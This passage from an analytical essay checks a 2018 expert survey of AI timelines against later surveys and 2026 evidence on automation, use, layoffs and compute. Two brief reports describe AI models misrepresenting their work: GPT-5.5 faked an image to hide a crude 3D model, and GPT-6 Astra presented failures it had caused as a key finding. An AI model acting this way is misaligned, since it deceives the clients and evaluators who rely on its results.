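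The HLAI attendees account for about half of the remaining gap between 2043 and 2050. Without them, the 2018 median would be about 29 years, or 2047. Zhang's standard was also slightly higher, because the machines had to beat the median paid worker. After these adjustments, the two surveys nearly agree.

The 2018 conference attendees' 99% forecast was later than those in the other surveys, but their 90% forecast was not. If the attendees had simply been more sceptical than the authors who answered the other surveys, both forecasts should have been later. This suggests that the difference came from something about the 99% question or its place in the sequence.

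Respondents who see only one threshold may hardly react to how high it is. With the same method of aggregation, the 2016 respondents put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 42 years away, and the 2019 respondents put a 50% chance of machines doing more than 90% of tasks 41 years away. Gruetzemacher's respondents, who saw both levels, put 25 years between machines doing 90% and 99% of tasks. There is a little evidence that respondents do react to a single threshold. Zhang's team also asked 49 people from the 2016 survey the original HLMI question, and they gave 2076, compared with the new respondents' 2060 for the easier target. But that group's 2016 forecast of 2062 was already later than average, and the change was not statistically significant.

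Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee say that their lower levels of automation address "a limitation of previous studies". They argue that experts can forecast these levels without imagining self-improving AI or a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that large changes along the way could alter later progress. The comparison with Zhang's survey gives some support for asking about several levels. If people give much the same date for "almost everything" and "everything" when asked about only one, then asking about several levels reveals a distinction that the other surveys miss.

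The Grace surveys also had intermediate targets, including 32 milestones in 2016, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. These are less informative about the economy as a whole, but it is much easier to tell when AI has reached them than when it can do half of all human tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the lower levels have the least uncertainty, which is true only if uncertainty is measured in years. For 50% of tasks, the median date for a 90% chance is almost six times as far away as the median date for a 10% chance, while for 99% of tasks it is between three and four times as far. Asking about several levels was an improvement, and it would have been a larger one if the researchers had varied the order or shown some people only one level.

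### Which date later writers used

The survey covered five scenarios and summarised the forecasts for each in three ways (the median response, the mean and the median aggregate), so later writers could choose which dates to cite. AI Impacts lists the survey with a 10% chance by 2046, a 50% chance by 2074 and a 90% chance by 2117. These dates match the median aggregate forecast for a broad system that can do 99% of tasks, which is the latest of the five aggregate forecasts. The 50% date is also the latest in AI Impacts' list of timeline surveys. AI Impacts says that estimates made after 2016 put a 10% chance in the 2030s, except for this survey's.

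Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares earlier forecasts with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 forecasters debated long-term risks in 2022. It gives 2068 as the date from the 2018 survey. This fits the median response of 50 years, which is the same for both 99% scenarios, and also the rounded aggregate for narrow systems. Hadshar labels the date "~HLMI", along with 2061 from Grace's 2016 survey and 2060 from Zhang's, and concludes that surveys of machine learning experts put HLMI between 2060 and 2068. The three dates come from different questions. If the post had used the 90% scenario, which is closest to Zhang's definition, the range would have started at 2043.

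Our World in Data charts individual answers from the 2018 survey beside those from Zhang's survey and Grace's 2022 survey. The 2018 answers are those for narrow systems, from the question about AI systems "collectively" doing 99% of human tasks, because this definition seemed the most comparable, according to the chart's notes. That is reasonable for Grace's survey but less so for Zhang's. Plotting individuals is a good choice because it shows that answers range from a few years to never, which a single date hides. Also according to the notes, everyone in 2018 had fixed-probabilities questions, while the other surveys mixed the two forms, but the chart doesn't adjust for this.

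The World Economic Forum republished the article as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023). Its opening summary says that 90% of those in the field find it plausible that the AI transformation could happen within 100 years. The original figure is narrower but stronger, since 90% of respondents to Grace's 2022 survey gave a date within 100 years for a 50% chance of human-level AI.

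### Expert timelines in 2026

Grace's team does not seem to have published a survey later than the one from October 2023. The newest large panel is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

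The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. These years assume that AGI arrives by 2100, so they are earlier than the year by which the overall chance reaches 50%. For the experts, that year is about 2057, if one treats their medians as a single person's view and interpolates.

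The closest 2018 forecast is a 50% chance by about 2051 of a broad system that can do 90% of human tasks. The 2026 definition is easier to meet in that it leaves out physical work, but harder in that it requires a top professional's performance in every occupation, while the 2018 definition would allow the system to fail completely at some. The two dates don't show that experts had become more pessimistic. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how much AI would affect society by 2040, both groups had raised their estimates within nine months.

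Other groups expect AGI much sooner. 80,000 Hours reports that, as of February 2026, participants on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, even though Metaculus's definition includes robotics. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 from people who took its previous survey, but it uses "HLMI" in another sense, to mean AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, and the same is probably true of the AI Futures Project survey.

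## How the near-term forecasts compare with events

Most of the dates in the 2018 survey are still decades away, but some questions covered the years up to 2028, and those answers can now be partly checked.

### How much human work AI could do

The median estimates were that AI could feasibly do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018, 40% in five years (2023) and 60% in ten (2028). A straight line between the last two estimates passes 50% at the start of 2026 and reaches about 53% in December 2026. When asked directly about the 50% scenario, the same people gave a median of ten years, or 2028. The two dates for 50% are about two and a half years apart, a small gap for such rough estimates.

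Respondents disagreed so widely that their answers covered the entire range of possible shares, and Gruetzemacher and his coauthors concluded that the answers had "minimal value for quantitative forecasting". They saw a hint of consensus in the shape of the distributions, because the answers for 2018 and 2023 had a long tail toward high shares while those for 2028 had a long tail toward low ones. But any scale that stops at 0% and 100% would produce roughly this pattern, since a median of 21.5% leaves most of the room for outliers above it and a median of 60% leaves more room below.

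Some of the disagreement among respondents was about what AI could already do in 2018. If one person says that a technology can do 10% of human tasks and another says 60% of the same technology, they are probably counting different things. Anyone checking the forecasts also has to decide what to count.

Researchers have since measured at least four things that might be compared with the forecasts: the tasks that AI could do or speed up in principle (usually called exposure), the tasks people actually use it for, the paid work it completes to an acceptable standard, and the jobs lost to it. The survey asked what AI could feasibly do at the level of a typical human, which none of these quite measures.

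### Exposure and use

The most widely used exposure ratings come from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They judged whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, could at least halve the time a task takes. A task scores 1 if the LLM can do this alone, 0.5 if it needs extra software, and 0 otherwise. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of the AI company Anthropic calculated that 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations is exposed by this measure, as is 90% of the work in office and administrative occupations.

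These numbers are far above the survey's forecasts, but they measure something easier, because they include tasks that an LLM only helps a person do faster. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time with an LLM still does part of the work. The ratings also leave out machines that do physical work, though the survey's definition of human tasks includes physical work.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) fills that gap for the United States. Its index counts autonomous machines that sense and act, and finds that they can do three-quarters of physical tasks, which make up 34% of all working hours. Together, robots and LLMs cover about 80% of job tasks by working time. Most of the robots can do the work only in limited settings, though, and they are cheap enough to compete with people for just 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will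 take 40 years to reach 10%. (The price doesn't count against the survey's forecasts, which had no condition about cost, but the limited settings might.)

Exposure gives much higher figures than the measure most respondents had in mind. According to Anthropic, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work that they previously couldn't. Extrapolating backwards at that rate implies that they could already do about 70% of physical work in 2018, or roughly 32% of all working hours. That is well above the respondents' median of 21.5%, even without counting any software. So the 80% exposure figure, though higher than the forecast of 60%, doesn't show that AI is ahead of schedule.

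To measure use, Massenkoff and McCrory combined the exposure ratings with a database of the tasks in about 800 US occupations and records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models. They counted an exposed task as covered if enough people used Claude for it at work. They gave full weight to full automation and half weight to use that assisted a person. Claude covered 33% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, about a third of the share rated as exposed. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had no coverage.

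People can use AI either less or more than its abilities would suggest. Legal restrictions, missing software or the need for a human check can keep them from using it for something it does well. For example, Anthropic did not observe anyone using Claude to authorize drug refills, a task that the exposure ratings class as fully feasible for an LLM. The data also miss the use of other companies' models. Conversely, people may use AI for work it does badly and then correct the result. An earlier Anthropic report partly addressed this problem by weighting coverage by Claude's success rate. Anthropic found that Claude was proficient in large parts of some jobs, such as data entry and database architecture.

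### Paid work and jobs

The Remote Labor Index is closer to what the respondents were asked about, at least for digital work. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test was new, and that less than a year later Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%.

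Human evaluation matters a great deal here, because automated judging can be more lenient. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, when people had passed only 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom. The 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured, but a judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

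AI's 15.8% success rate on the Remote Labor Index probably understates the share of tasks that AI can do, because a project contains many tasks and one bad result can make the whole project unacceptable. The size of the understatement is unknown. If a project has five parts, for example, and AI has a 70% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it will finish the whole project acceptably only 17% of the time.

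Even much higher scores on such tests would not show that AI could take over whole professions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. If scores were high, it would expect workers to shift from doing the work themselves to delegating it to AI, as has happened in software engineering.

Epoch has also tested AI on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but their work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs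 could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including newer ones from both companies. Again, none met the employee standard on any task. This is partly a result of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. If Epoch removes every task that AI masters, no model will appear to meet the standard, however much AI improves.

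Job losses can occur in both physical and digital work, but they are the least direct of the four measures of feasibility. Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of US workers whose jobs had the highest observed use of AI with unemployment among those whose jobs had none. The gap had hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. They also found that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an occupation highly exposed to AI, but this drop was barely statistically significant.

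Layoff announcements suggest a larger effect, though it is still small relative to the economy. CBINEWS's *研究报告：体力劳动也无法免疫AI冲击* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 45,849 job cuts by US employers in June 2026, 14,029 of them attributed to AI. The total attributed to AI since 2021 was 173,568, or about one US job in a thousand. Employers may also find AI a more flattering explanation for layoffs than weak sales. The wider labor market was recovering at the time, and in September Berger saw mounting evidence that the recovery had regained momentum (*High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, 2026).

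### Was 40% by 2023 right?

The robot figures help to show what the forecasts would require. If the three-quarters of physical work that robots can do fills 34% of US working hours, all physical work fills about 45%, which leaves 55% for everything else. Software that could do every non-physical task would therefore still fall short of the 60% forecast for 2028. (This counts hours, whereas the survey counted each distinct task once, so it is only a rough guide.)

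| | 40% in 2023 | 60% in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-physical work needed if robots in limited settings count | about 12% | a little under half |
| Share needed if no robots count | about 73% | more than all of it |

If robots are included, the 2023 forecast was almost certainly right, because it required AI to do only 12% of non-physical work, and LLMs could already draft, translate and summarize text that year. If robots are excluded, the forecast was almost certainly wrong, because it required AI to do 73% of desk work. AI agents still failed 97.5% of freelance projects when the Remote Labor Index launched, so they were surely not capable of that much in 2023.

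The respondents thought that AI could do 21.5% of tasks in 2018, so they can't have been counting every robot that worked in a controlled setting, since those alone would have brought the figure to about 32%. By their stricter standard, the forecast of 40% in 2023 was probably too early. The 60% forecast for 2028 is still open. The software half looks fairly plausible at the current pace, but robots, which have progressed much more slowly, would also have to do a good deal of physical work outside controlled settings.

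### The calibration questions

To test calibration, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee gave each respondent four milestones that could plausibly happen within about three years and asked how likely each was. Three questions were the same for everyone, and the fourth depended on the city.

| Question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Level 4 self-driving cars available by the end of 2019 | Arguable |
| Level 5 self-driving cars available by the end of 2021 | No |
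| Quality of DeepMind's milestones | Depends on the wording |
| Stockholm: OpenAI beats a professional team at Dota 2 | Not in 2018, but yes in April 2019 |
| Prague: deepfakes affect the 2018 US elections | No known case |

A level 4 car needs no human driver within a limited area or set of conditions, while a level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could. In late 2019 Waymo was giving some passengers near Phoenix rides with nobody at the wheel, but it didn't offer them to the general public until October 2020. Whether level 4 cars were "available" in 2019 depends on whether a small pilot counts. No company had a level 5 car by the end of 2021.

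Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. OpenAI's system lost to professionals at the game's world championship in August 2018 and beat the reigning world champions the following April. The preprint doesn't give the question's deadline, but the researchers call it "very near-term", so they probably meant the August matches. Those matches took place during the Prague conference, which would explain why the researchers asked people there about deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) instead.

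The preprint's description isn't enough to score the DeepMind question. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made a breakthrough in predicting protein structures in 2020 that most people would call a high-quality milestone, but the question may have required something quite different.

The preprint doesn't report the probabilities that respondents gave, so readers can't score the forecasts even where the outcome is clear. Even with those probabilities, four questions would be a weak test. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is 70% sure of each of four independent predictions will get at least two wrong about a third of the time.

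Because some of the outcomes were not yet known in July 2019, the researchers tried a substitute they called naïve calibration. They reasoned that nobody without inside information should be certain about the future, so they separated out the 41 of 157 respondents who had answered 0% or 100% to at least one of the four questions. They then reran their regressions with membership in this group as an extra predictor.

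The rule is too crude to identify bad forecasters. Someone who gave level 5 cars a 0% chance of arriving by the end of 2021 was right, and would get a perfect score on that question under any standard scoring rule. Many people who type 0% mean only that something is very unlikely.

For the two 99% scenarios, the new predictor had a statistically significant association with the gap between a respondent's 10% and 90% dates (p = 0.031 for narrow systems and 0.011 for a broad one). The coefficients are positive, which means the group coded as 1 gave wider ranges of dates, but the preprint doesn't say whether that group was the people who had been certain about something or everyone else. One would expect overconfident people to give narrower ranges, so the result fits that expectation only if the group was everyone else.

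The table of how much variation the regressions explained is harder still to interpret.

| | Date: original | Date: with naïve calibration | Gap: original | Gap: with naïve calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | 6.1% | 5.7% | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | 7.8% | 6.5% | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| 90% of tasks, broad | 16.3% | 15.2% | 13.1% | 14.1% |
| 99% of tasks, narrow | 7.5% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
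| 99% of tasks, broad | 7.5% | 9.4% | 5.6% | 11.4% |

Six of the ten values fall when the researchers add the predictor. That can't happen in an ordinary regression on the same data, because an extra predictor can't reduce how much the regression explains. Some versions of the statistic include a penalty for extra predictors, but with about 150 respondents the penalty would be at most about 0.7 percentage points, and four of the values fall by more than one point.

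The most likely explanation is that the two sets of regressions used different respondents. For narrow systems and 90% of tasks, the naïve calibration predictor has a coefficient of −0.001 for the date, so adding it should have left the other coefficients almost unchanged. But the coefficient for attending the HLAI conference moved from −0.676 to −0.645.

Gruetzemacher and his coauthors saw the clearest improvement in the scenario where a broad system can do 99% of tasks. But that improvement may not be real if the probable copying error in the 99% scenarios affects the original values for this scenario. They also write that the new predictor slightly reduced the p-values for the HLAI conference, when all ten went up. They called the results inconclusive and recommended a more carefully designed experiment, which seems right.

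### Computing power

For the last two questions, respondents saw a graph from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) showing that the computing used to train notable AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months over the previous six years. They estimated the probability that this trend would last another five years and another ten. Their median aggregate forecast put the chance of it lasting another ten years above 75%.

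That was a remarkable thing to be confident about. Doubling every 3.5 months means growing about 11-fold in a year.

| | Per year | Over five years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend shown to respondents | 11-fold | 145,000-fold | 21-billion-fold |
| Growth of 4 to 5 times a year | 4- to 5-fold | 1,000- to 3,100-fold | 1- to 10-million-fold |

A training run that cost $1 million in 2018 would need 21 billion times as much computing by 2028. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, it would cost about $650 trillion, several times what the whole world produces in a year. Presumably few respondents did this calculation, since a straight line on a logarithmic graph looks easy to extend.

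The lower row of the table matches Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that training compute for the most advanced models had doubled every five to six months since 2010. After five years at that rate, compute is about 50 to 140 times below the trend that the respondents saw. The respondents were badly wrong if "this trend" meant the doubling time on the graph, which is the more natural reading, but they may still turn out to be right if it meant exponential growth at any speed.

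This comparison is the closest thing to a real test of the respondents' forecasting, and it gives little reason to trust their other answers. It also weakens the claim, made in the journal version's highlights, that the computing forecasts make extreme labor-displacing AI plausible within the decade. Computing has not grown at the rate most respondents expected, though such AI may be plausible for other reasons, including better algorithms.

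The final question was how much faster AI would progress if all researchers had unlimited computing. A bare majority, 51.2%, thought the rate of progress would at least double. Nobody can check this directly. But nearly half expected less than a doubling, so many of the respondents who were so confident that computing would grow can't have thought progress depended on it very heavily.
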